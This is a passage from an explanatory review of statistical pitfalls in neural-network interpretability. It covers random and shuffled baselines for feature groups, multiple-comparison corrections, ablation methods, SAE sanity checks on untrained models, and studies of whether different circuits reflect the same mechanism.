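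Units may still be harder to label. Patel and colleagues applied their pipeline to both kinds of graph for the same 100 questions about capitals, and it placed 60.2% of transcoder features in supernodes but only 21.6% of MLP units. They suggest that many units don't correspond to a clean concept. The percentages exaggerate the difference because each graph kept about 148 units but only 45 transcoder features, so the average number placed in supernodes was higher for units (32 compared with 27). The unit graphs still lacked some important groups. For a question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont. Grouping by attribution profile may suit units better, since it can place a unit by its effects even when no short description fits what activates it.

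## Testing a group against chance

A method that links features will find connected groups even when its links mean nothing. Take 400 nodes, which stand for aligned features, and link each pair with a probability of 0.005, whatever the features respond to. Each node then has about two links on average. A large random graph like this contains one giant component, and a short argument gives its size. A node stays outside the giant component only if none of its neighbours belongs to it. If nodes have $c$ links on average and the giant component covers a share $S$ of the graph, a node has $cS$ neighbours inside it on average, and the chance of having none is about $e^{-cS}$. Therefore

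$$1-S=e^{-cS}$$

For $c=2$, the solution is $S\approx0.80$, so about 320 of the 400 nodes form a single group without any mechanism behind it.

If nodes have fewer than one link on average, the only solution is $S=0$, and no giant component forms. At an average of 0.5 links, about 240 nodes have no links at all. The others form nearly 60 groups, and the largest usually has fewer than a dozen members. This would look like a better result, because the groups could be mistaken for dozens of circuits small enough for a person to read.

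The number of links depends on the threshold for linking. Researchers who raise the threshold until the groups are a convenient size may only be reducing the graph to less than one link per node. The number and size of the groups are therefore not evidence that the groups compute anything.

### Shuffling the labels

Real feature graphs have structure that random graphs lack. Their links run only between layers, and broad concepts such as "animal" have many neighbours. If dogs are similar to cats and cats to lions, dogs and lions are probably similar too. Because of this structure, a feature graph splits into different groups from a random graph with the same number of links, so we can learn little about the network by comparing the two. A fairer test keeps every link in place and shuffles the concept labels among the features within each layer.

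Suppose two layers have 20 features each, half labelled as animals and half as furniture. We find 60 links between the layers by ablation, and 45 join features with the same theme. If we shuffle the labels many times, about 30 links will join matching themes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. The observed 45 is almost four standard deviations above that average, so features in this network tend to influence later features on the same theme. A count of 33 would not be evidence of this, because it is within one standard deviation of the average.

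This test works only if the links come from something other than the labels. Massidda and Bacciu link two directions using only their layers and concept labels. Shuffling the labels within each layer leaves the same labels in the same layers, so their rule produces the same graph with different directions attached, and the groups are just as numerous and coherent. Distinguishing the real groups from the shuffled ones would require a measurement on the network itself, such as the effect of one direction on another.

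### Coherence by construction

Circular analysis means selecting items by some property and then presenting that property as a finding. Méloux and colleagues mention it among the errors that once gave brain-imaging studies spuriously large correlations. For example, if 1,000 features have nothing to do with dogs, their measured correlations with "dog" in a small sample might still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten highest would average about 0.27, which looks like a modest but real association, but the same ten would average about zero on new images.

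Scoring a group on new data corrects for scores that were high only by chance in the original sample, but it doesn't help when the selection rule guarantees the result. If a method groups features because their descriptions are similar, those descriptions will still be similar on any data. Evidence for such a group has to come from a property the method didn't use to select it.

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, give an example of a meaningless score that looks good. They sorted 2,048 SAE features of GPT-2 small into ten clusters by comparing which tokens occur together around each feature's strong activations. They gave each feature a coarse label, such as "symbolic" for punctuation and digits or "alphabetic" for letters. The clusters had a purity of 0.757, so about three quarters of the features had the most common label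 in their cluster.

However, a clustering with no mostly alphabetic cluster had a purity of 0.754. That is evidently just the share of symbolic features, so ten random clusters would have scored about the same. Clustering by the features' top tokens raised purity to 0.853, but the labels came from the same tokens, so this comparison is partly circular. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues treat the small differences in purity with caution and make no claim about mechanisms.

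### What each baseline can rule out

Random groups provide a reference point only if they resemble the real group in the right respects. The usual comparisons run roughly from weak to strong:

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random units from anywhere | Removing any units does this much damage | The group lies in more important layers |
| Equally many random units from the same layers | Size and position account for the effect | The group's members are more active or influential individually |
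| Units with equal activity or influence | Individual importance accounts for the effect | The members share a topic but don't interact |
| The same links with shuffled labels | Any labels would fit the groups this well | The labels reflect the data, not anything the network learned |
| The same method on an untrained network | Architecture and data produce such groups without training | A different group would do the same job |

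The order is only rough because the first three comparisons test a group's effect, while the last two test the labels and the method. A claim that a labelled group works together needs support from both kinds of comparison.

Méloux and colleagues list several comparisons that fall between a trained network and a fully random one. A researcher can randomise a single block, randomly rotate a layer's activations or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each isolates a different source of apparent structure, and several take no more compute than one run of the network.

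Random groups can also score above zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits reach a faithfulness of around 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so a circuit that scores 0.25 there has recovered little more than a random one would.

### From random groups to a p-value

Suppose we score a group by the damage from ablating it, and do the same for $B$ random groups. If $b$ of the random groups score at least as high, the p-value is

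$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The formula counts the real group as one more draw because, if it is no different from the random groups, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A group that beats all 99 random groups has a p-value of 0.01. With $B$ random groups, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.05 for 19 groups.

However, linking methods usually return many groups, and researchers naturally report the most impressive. If the group above was the best of 50, the Bonferroni correction multiplies its p-value by 50, which gives 0.5. This is slightly conservative. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 meaningless groups outscores all the random groups it is compared with is $1-0.99^{50}\approx0.39$. With either figure, chance could easily explain the result. To reach 0.05 after the correction, the group would have to be compared with at least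 999 random groups and outscore them all.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits cases where many groups do well. It limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted groups, rather than the chance of any false positive. We find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/50$, then accept the $k$ groups with the smallest p-values. If ten of the 50 groups have a p-value of 0.01, all ten pass, since the limit for the tenth is exactly 0.01. If only nine do and the other 41 have p-values above 0.05, no group passes. More random groups would help here, because they allow smaller p-values.

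Neither correction covers uncounted choices, such as the five thresholds a researcher tried before settling on one. A more thorough solution is to repeat the entire search, including the choice of threshold, on each shuffled version of the data and record the best score each time. The researcher can then compare the best real group with the best shuffled groups, which were selected by the same search.

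### Features from untrained networks

An untrained network has no learned circuits, so any group that a method finds there is a false positive. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

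The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. In the smallest model, the random version did worse, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models. Chen later found that counting marks can beat language models at fuzzing, and this flaw might explain some of the similarity. But trained and random versions of three smaller models also scored similarly on a test without marks, in which a language model judges whole passages.

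This is probably because an untrained transformer still represents each word by its own vector, and random layers don't erase the differences between words. An SAE can then learn a feature for the word "bank", and the description "the word bank" will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues replaced the word vectors with new random noise each time a word occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

The models did differ in the variety of tokens their features respond to. In trained models, this variety is greater in later layers, while in random models features still respond to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that good average scores are not proof of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing real.

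The problem may be worse for linking methods. A transformer with random weights also has a residual stream, which carries the signal for a word such as "bank" from layer to layer, so a linking rule would probably find a neat group of copies for every common word. It would be easy to run a linking method on a copy of the model with random weights and count the groups it finds.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Descriptions of this SAE's features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restricted SAE also matched or beat the ordinary one on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

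This baseline still leaves plenty of room for learning, though. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of around 0.02 with any given target. If training can turn it until its similarity to its starting point falls to 0.8, its similarity to the target can rise to about 0.6. Completely fixed directions did worse at editing, with scores of 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74. They still matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70 in one setting of a test that looks for a single feature predicting a concept. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

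Other measures distinguish trained from untrained networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the raw coordinates of three language models, without an SAE. In randomly initialised copies, the search found none of 175 concepts in two of the models and 11 in the third. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) measures connections between features instead of descriptions of them. It trains SAEs on the inputs and outputs of MLPs, encouraging each output feature to depend on few input features. The resulting connections were sparser in trained models than in random ones. This result is more relevant to circuits than a description score because it shows that training changes how features depend on one another.

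### Clusters of units against random clusters

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) makes one of the most careful comparisons with random groups. Its method uses no concept labels. It treats the units of an image classifier as nodes in a graph, where the strength of each link is either the absolute size of the weights between two units or the squared correlation of their activity. It then divides the graph into 16 or 32 clusters so that links within clusters are strong and links between them are weak. Because layers differ so much, the method splits each cluster by layer and compares each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

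Each group was measured in four ways. Importance is the accuracy the network loses when the group is removed. The other three measurements concern coherence. The first is the gap between the classes most and least affected by the removal, which should be large if the group serves particular classes. The second is how strongly the group responds to an image generated to activate the whole group as much as possible. The third is how decisively the network assigns that image to a class.

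To combine the groups in a network, they ranked each one against its random rivals, converted the rank to a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1 (low for a high score), and computed

$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Random groups give a value of 0.98 on average. A value of 1.5 could arise if about one group in five scored higher than all 19 random groups it was compared with and the rest did no better than chance. A second statistic describes the typical group by averaging $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the group's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of the random groups it is compared with. Values above 1 indicate that real groups tend to score higher than random ones. The two statistics can lead to different conclusions if a few groups score exceptionally well but most score lower than random ones.

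These are the results for clusters based on weights across the whole network, with $F$ first and the typical-group statistic second:

| Network and images | Loss of accuracy | Gap between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 1.29 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
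| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | not reported |

In all five networks, more groups than expected by chance caused unusually large damage when removed, but the typical group caused more damage than random groups in only two. The method is therefore good at finding some important groups, but a set of units isn't necessarily important just because it forms a cluster.

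More surprisingly, the damage from the clusters in VGG-16 was spread more evenly across the classes than the damage from random groups, even though it was greater overall. The third coherence measure also showed almost no link to particular classes. If strongly connected groups don't generally matter more for particular classes, we can't assume that a connected group labeled "clothing" matters mainly for pictures of clothes.

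In the CIFAR-10 network, groups based on correlation responded especially strongly to a single image, with values of up to 2.67 and 1.38. This result is partly circular, because units whose activity rises and falls together are easy to activate together. Groups based on weights avoid this problem, and in VGG-16 they did about as well as those based on correlation.

Hod and colleagues also considered whether their clusters might just be collections of redundant units. They retrained the CIFAR-10 network without two techniques that encourage redundancy. Removing the typical weight-based group then did slightly more damage than removing the comparison groups, whereas before it had done much less. This suggests that redundancy isn't the whole explanation. They report the same comparison for generated images, but those figures are identical to the ablation figures, apparently because of a copying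 error, so they add no support.

In a small experiment with separable tasks, Hod and colleagues trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits pictured side by side. Almost all clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the picture, and random groups showed this preference less clearly. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't identify what a group does or how groups relate to one another. The tests also treat each layer separately, so they can't show that units in successive layers work together.

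### Six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, started from circuits that other researchers had already described in detail. The nodes of these circuits are attention heads and MLP blocks, not labelled features, but the tests apply to any set of links. Two of the circuits are synthetic. A compiler wrote them into the weights of small transformers, so the correct answer is known. The other four come from trained models:

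- The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- The indirect-object circuit works out who received something, for example that John gave an apple to Mary.
- The greater-than circuit completes the end year of an event so that it falls after the start year.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

An ideal circuit would pass three tests. Equivalence means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model. Each should have about an even chance of outscoring the other on a random input, and the test allows anything between 40% and 60%. Independence means that the rest of the model retains no information about the task once the circuit is removed, so its scores should be unrelated to the full model's. Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary links. Shi and colleagues test this by adding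 a random path to the circuit, removing one of the path's links and measuring the effect. They repeat this at least 1,000 times, then look for links in the original circuit whose removal has no more effect than that of the random links, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of links.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
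| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |

None of the four circuits from trained models came close to equivalence. The indirect-object circuit outscored its model on 24% of inputs, and the others did so on 3% to 10%. The main text reports that the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's links matter more than random additions.

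The induction circuit passed the independence test, but the test used only 40 text sequences, which weakens the evidence. A circuit passes when the data show no significant relation, and this is more likely with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real failure.

They then compared the four circuits with 100 random ones, built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced their models' behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's links. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly better than random circuits with 30% of the links.

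Doing better than a random 90% of the model is easier than it sounds. Suppose a task needs 50 particular links. If we keep each link with a probability of 0.9, the chance of keeping all 50 is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so nearly every random circuit would lack at least one link the task needs. Shi and colleagues calculated how often their random circuits contained the whole published circuit, and found that this largely matched how often the random circuits performed as well as the published one.

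For all four published circuits, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing the same number of random links from the rest of the model. When the random links could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit, this held for all but the docstring circuit. Two of the circuits include many links that the task doesn't need. The greater-than circuit could lose about half of its links, and the indirect-object circuit about a fifth, with little effect on how well they reproduced their models.

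### Beating chance without being specific

Later work confirms that good circuits far outperform random ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four language models handle the difference between living and lifeless things. When its circuits first reached a faithfulness of 85%, random circuits of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Repeating the search on different samples of examples gave nearly the same circuits, with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.8 to 1.

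*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds a more difficult comparison, between each circuit and a random set with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. The researchers found circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. Accuracy on 200 new examples fell clearly more when they ablated the circuit than when they ablated the random set, on every task except Boolean logic.

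The researchers then ablated the circuits of the other tasks. With one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which many tasks presumably need. Comparison with a random set can't detect this overlap, because ablating parts that every task needs will also lower accuracy more than ablating a random set.

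Circuits of single units were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. Sparse features in Gemma 2 2B gave similar results. But the important units mostly differed from one example to the next. On average, only about 4% of the units in an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. A group of units can therefore affect one task far more than others and still leave out most of what the model uses on any particular example.

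## Interventions on a group, and rival groups

To ablate a group, a researcher replaces the original value of each unit with another value. The same units may seem essential with one replacement and irrelevant with another.

### Four kinds of replacement

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, compares four ways to intervene on a group of units:

- *Zero ablation* sets every value to zero.
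- *Mean ablation* uses each unit's average over a separate set of inputs.
- *Resampling* uses the values that the units take on a different input.
- *Patching* uses the values from an input that the researcher has picked for its content.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" and two of its units each add their activation to the score for "Paris". One unit is steady, with an activation of 2.5 on every question. The other has an activation of 3 on questions about France, which make up a tenth of the total, and 0 on the rest. Overwriting each unit lowers the score for "Paris" by these amounts:

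| Replacement | Steady unit | France unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | 3 |
| Average over all questions | 0 | 2.7 |
| Value from "What is the capital of Germany?" | 0 | 3 |
| Value from "What is the currency of France?" | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the two units look about equally important, although only one is related to France. The two middle rows show how they differ. The last row shows that the France unit represents the country, not the request, since its value is the same whether the request is for the capital or the currency.

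Each replacement has a weakness. A unit may never take the value zero in normal use, so some of the damage from setting it to zero may come from giving later layers activity unlike any that occurred in training. An average can be just as unnatural, as 0.3 would be for the France unit. Values from another input are realistic, but they can add new information. If the German question also activates units that promote "Berlin", part of the fall in the lead of "Paris" comes from the added support for "Berlin".

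A content-matched control replaces a group's values with those from comparable inputs. It can detect only information that differs between the inputs. If every question asks for a capital, replacing one question's values with another's can't reveal a unit that represents "capital".

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A group is necessary for a behaviour if the model loses the behaviour when the group alone is disabled. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the information other parts normally supply. It is specific if intervening on it affects this behaviour much more than other behaviours.

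*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how patching can test whether a group is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Patching uses a clean input and a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information. *Noising* writes the group's corrupted values into the clean run, which tests necessity. *Denoising* writes the group's clean values into the corrupted run, which tests sufficiency. The faithfulness scores in earlier sections use a harsher test of sufficiency, which ablates everything outside the group.

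A group can pass the test for necessity but fail the test for sufficiency, or vice versa. If a car feature requires both a wheel and a window, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary.

Neither test measures specificity. To measure it, a researcher has to apply the same intervention to other tasks, as in the previous section's comparison of circuits across tasks, or to other inputs of the same task. A content-matched control is useful here because it preserves whatever the group does on all of those inputs.

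### Backup components

A model can compensate for an ablation while it runs. In the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that take over when the main ones are ablated. McGrath and colleagues later described the same kind of compensation more generally and named it the Hydra effect.

Suppose a group contributes 4 points to an answer's lead of 5. When we ablate the group, backup heads in later layers add 3 extra points, so the lead falls only from 5 to 4. If we look only at the output, we will estimate the group's contribution as 1 instead of 4. To find the direct contribution, we can hold the later components at their original values during the ablation. We can also ablate the backups together with the group if we know where they are.

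Sometimes several routes are active from the start. Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which parallel pathways wrote the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, although those units generally represent concepts related to the fact. Ablating one of several parallel routes may reduce the answer's lead over other answers without changing the answer itself, so it is better to measure the lead.

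### The "Lion King" units

Cammarata's October 2026 essay describes an intervention on a group of 18 "Lion King" units in Qwen3-32B, found using an attribution graph. Without the intervention, the model answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the lion who kills the hero's father. Yavuz reports that removing the units changes the answer to "Simba", the hero's name, and that the probability of "Scar" is then 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random units from the same layers are removed.

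The random control is appropriate, and the experiment shows that the group matters to this answer, but what the group contributes is less clear. "Simba" is also a character in the film, so the model evidently still had information about *The Lion King* without its "Lion King" units. Small models also make this kind of mistake without any intervention. For example, they may output "Denmark", the intermediate step, when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Removing the group may therefore have disrupted the second step of the reasoning more than the model's information about the film.

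Yavuz notes that the public write-up omits how the size of 18 was chosen, how the units were removed and what smaller subsets would do. To study such questions, Yavuz built groups of 12 units in smaller models. Each group has only $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

### A group that passes the usual checks

In the first experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other. For each question, Yavuz ablated the hidden units in two layers one at a time and chose the six with the largest measured effects, plus the next six by a derivative-based estimate. All interventions applied only to the last token of the prompt.

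Tests of the 12 units gave more evidence for a circuit than many reports of circuits do. Zeroing the units reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units from the same layers had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing any subset was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing each of its units alone. Rephrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of the subsets, and zeroing a group chosen on the first ten questions reduced the margin by 24% on ten new ones.

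Yavuz then replaced the 12 units' values with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Using averages over other questions made no difference either. The units' values are nearly the same from question to question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12, much like the steady unit in the example above.

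One unit had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even when the two options were swapped. A unit with a constant activation adds the same vector to the residual stream each time, which can't by itself favour "A" on some questions and "B" on others. The unit presumably changes how later parts of the model use other signals.

The group may well help the model answer multiple-choice questions in general. Resampling among capital questions couldn't reveal this, because they are all multiple-choice. But there is no evidence that the units carry information about Paris, and a researcher who relied on zero ablation and a random control could easily have concluded that they do.

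### From Scar to Simba

For the second experiment, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives an intermediate answer (Simba), and the second gives the final answer (Scar). Three small models answered nearly all the single steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. The experiment used the questions that a model got right with a margin of at least 1, where the margin is now the logit of the final answer minus that of the intermediate answer.

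While the model processed the combined question, the intervention set 12 units to the values they take on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz chose the units for which this reduced the margin most.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Model prefers the intermediate answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Its text starts with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
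| Model prefers it after patching 12 random units | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is sometimes lower than the second because the rule about wording is strict. For a question about the birthplace of the scientist behind relativity, Qwen's text began "Albert Einstein was born", which doesn't count as starting with "Einstein". The rule can also be lenient, since "Liverpool, England" counts as a switch to Liverpool even though the correct answer, England, comes right after.

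Patching lowered the logit of the final answer by a median of 3.7 and raised that of the intermediate answer by 4.1, so it did more than damage the final answer. Zeroing a separately chosen group lowered the final answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the intermediate one's by only 2.7. In one case, zeroing changed the model's answer for the birthplace of the painter of the Mona Lisa from Italy to France, which is neither the final answer nor the intermediate one.

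Two further tests show how closely the effect is tied to the question. Here are the median reductions as a share of the original margin, where anything above 1 means that the model prefers the intermediate answer:

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from the question's own first step | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Patch from a different two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
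| Use the same units on a different question, patching from that question's own first step | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The second row is roughly half the first, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the answer to Scar's question rather than from bringing in Simba. These estimates are rough, with an interval for Qwen from 0.02 to 1.40. The other question in this control also differs both in its topic and in having two steps. The third row makes it unlikely that the units carried a general signal to stop after the first step, because such a signal should have worked on other questions too.

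The evidence for specific content is therefore much better here than for the capitals, though Yavuz doesn't claim that the units represent only the intermediate answer.

### How much of the group is needed

The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, patching as few as four units was enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Across the questions on which the full group worked, the smallest effective subset had a median size of four units in Qwen and two in the other models, and sometimes a single unit was enough.

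Often, two subsets with no units in common could each change the model's preference. This was true for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Yavuz identified these pairs by the margin and didn't check the text the model would generate. In the one case where the text was checked, Qwen's *Lion King* group, the four effective subsets all shared the same two units.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, but we would expect such a pattern from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of 12 units lowers the margin by 1, independently of the others. If the margin is 3, any four units will change the preference, so the group splits into three separate subsets that are each sufficient. With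 the same units and a margin of 8, it takes nine to change the preference, and any two sets of nine share at least six units.

Two separate subsets can be parts of one sum that are each large enough, rather than two rival mechanisms. If patching four units changes an answer, the intervention is sufficient to change it, but this does not show that those four units normally produce it.

In the subset tests, adding up the effects of single units predicted the effects of subsets well, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.90, though the subsets' effects were about 20% smaller than the sums. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum. Most units at the last token therefore seem to affect the answer separately, and few pairs matter only in combination. However, Yavuz selected units mainly for their individual effects, which makes this result more likely, and numerical noise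 could have hidden small interactions.

The study is also small. It covers models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, uses one random group per question, and doesn't test the 18 units in Qwen3-32B. Its most practical lesson is to report any group intervention with a content-matched control, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and the original margin.

### Rival explanations of a tiny network

Yavuz looked for alternatives only among 12 selected units, but researchers can search a very small network exhaustively. Before the dead-salmon paper, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

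Researchers tested two ways of explaining a network. In the first, they look for a circuit that reproduces the network's output by itself, then interpret its units as logic gates. An interpretation counts as valid if the gates' values always follow from the units' activations and from one another. In the second, they start with an algorithm and look for units that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and check that both give the same output.

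Neither approach led to a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the output without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm matched the network perfectly under intervention, and the same algorithm could match it in several places.

A made-up network shows how two circuits can both be perfect. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Suppose four hidden units compute the pieces, and the output unit adds them up:

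$$y=\tfrac12(\text{or}-\text{and})+\tfrac12(\text{only A}+\text{only B})$$

The network outputs "true" if $y$ is above 0.25. When exactly one input is true, each half contributes 0.5, and otherwise each contributes 0. We can therefore delete either half without changing any output. Each half is sufficient but not necessary, and the two correspond to different algorithms. A search that stops at the first perfect circuit will find only one of these algorithms.

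In this example, the full explanation is that the network does both. Different interpretations of the same circuit are harder to reconcile, because they are conflicting accounts of what the same units do. Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

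### Different circuits, one computation?

Two 2026 studies examined whether different circuits in real language models are different mechanisms, and their findings seem to conflict. Both use circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, without concept labels.

In a June paper, Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model reads a random sequence of words, sees the first five again, and has to repeat the word that followed them. They used five conditions, drawing the words from one of four bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran the same search three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

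In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their connections on average, close to the 39% shared by two searches within the same band. The low overlap between bands therefore does not necessarily mean that rare and common words use separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues also started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in just one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the other bands. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by about one point. They call the apparent difference between bands *phantom specialization*.

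To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the search found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

In August 2026, Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* examined what happens when analysts make different but defensible choices. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst would write an incompatible one. Mahale varied the search method, the kind of ablation, the corrupted inputs, the measure of success, the threshold, the prompt format and the sample of prompts. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour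 is located and how many components it involves.

| | June study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a sequence | Identifying an indirect object |
| What varied | Word frequency and sample | Seven analytic choices |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 distinct |
| Shared connections | 37% to 79% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
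| Pairs right or wrong on the same examples | 78% to 93%, except in the smallest model | 60% |

Pairs of Mahale's analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28%) was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers.

Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate fell to 27%, against 42% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the model, but analysts would still often disagree about where the behaviour is located.

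### What agreement can show

Mahale calls phantom specialization the strongest objection to the study's design. If every search returns a different but equivalent circuit, disagreement about the details may not matter. To answer it, Mahale used Makou and colleagues' own measure of whether two circuits are right on the same examples, then corrected it for chance with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

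Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the circuits' accuracy alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so Mahale concludes they aren't interchangeable.

The same correction for chance agreement weakens part of the June study. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of examples. In the four larger Pythia models, circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, which implies a chance agreement of 79% to 92%. The observed agreement was almost the same, at 78% to 93%, so it shows little beyond the fact that the circuits are about equally accurate.

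But agreement between two circuits' answers can't show whether they use the same mechanism. If both are right on 95% of examples and make their few mistakes at random, kappa will be close to zero even if their mechanisms are the same. Conversely, the two halves of the XOR network above agree on every input but use different algorithms.

Many of Mahale's circuits may not perform the task at all. A third of them have just ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits are right only about 51% of the time. If the score depends on which of two names the circuit makes more likely, this is no better than chance, and circuits that perform at chance can be expected to differ from one another.

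Makou and colleagues had already given a reason to expect such failures when they warned that methods like Mahale's, which score each connection separately with derivatives, can select disconnected pieces that don't work as a circuit. In their four larger models, circuits from one such method reached only 2% to 15% accuracy. Circuits of the same size from their main method, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, reached 88% to 96%.

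The best evidence for the June conclusion is that connections found with one band of words help just as much with the others. Makou and colleagues also swapped the whole residual stream at the last token between inputs from different bands, and the model's answer followed the swap at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence because the stream already contains the answer late in the network, so the swap can succeed even if the model computed that answer in different ways for different bands.

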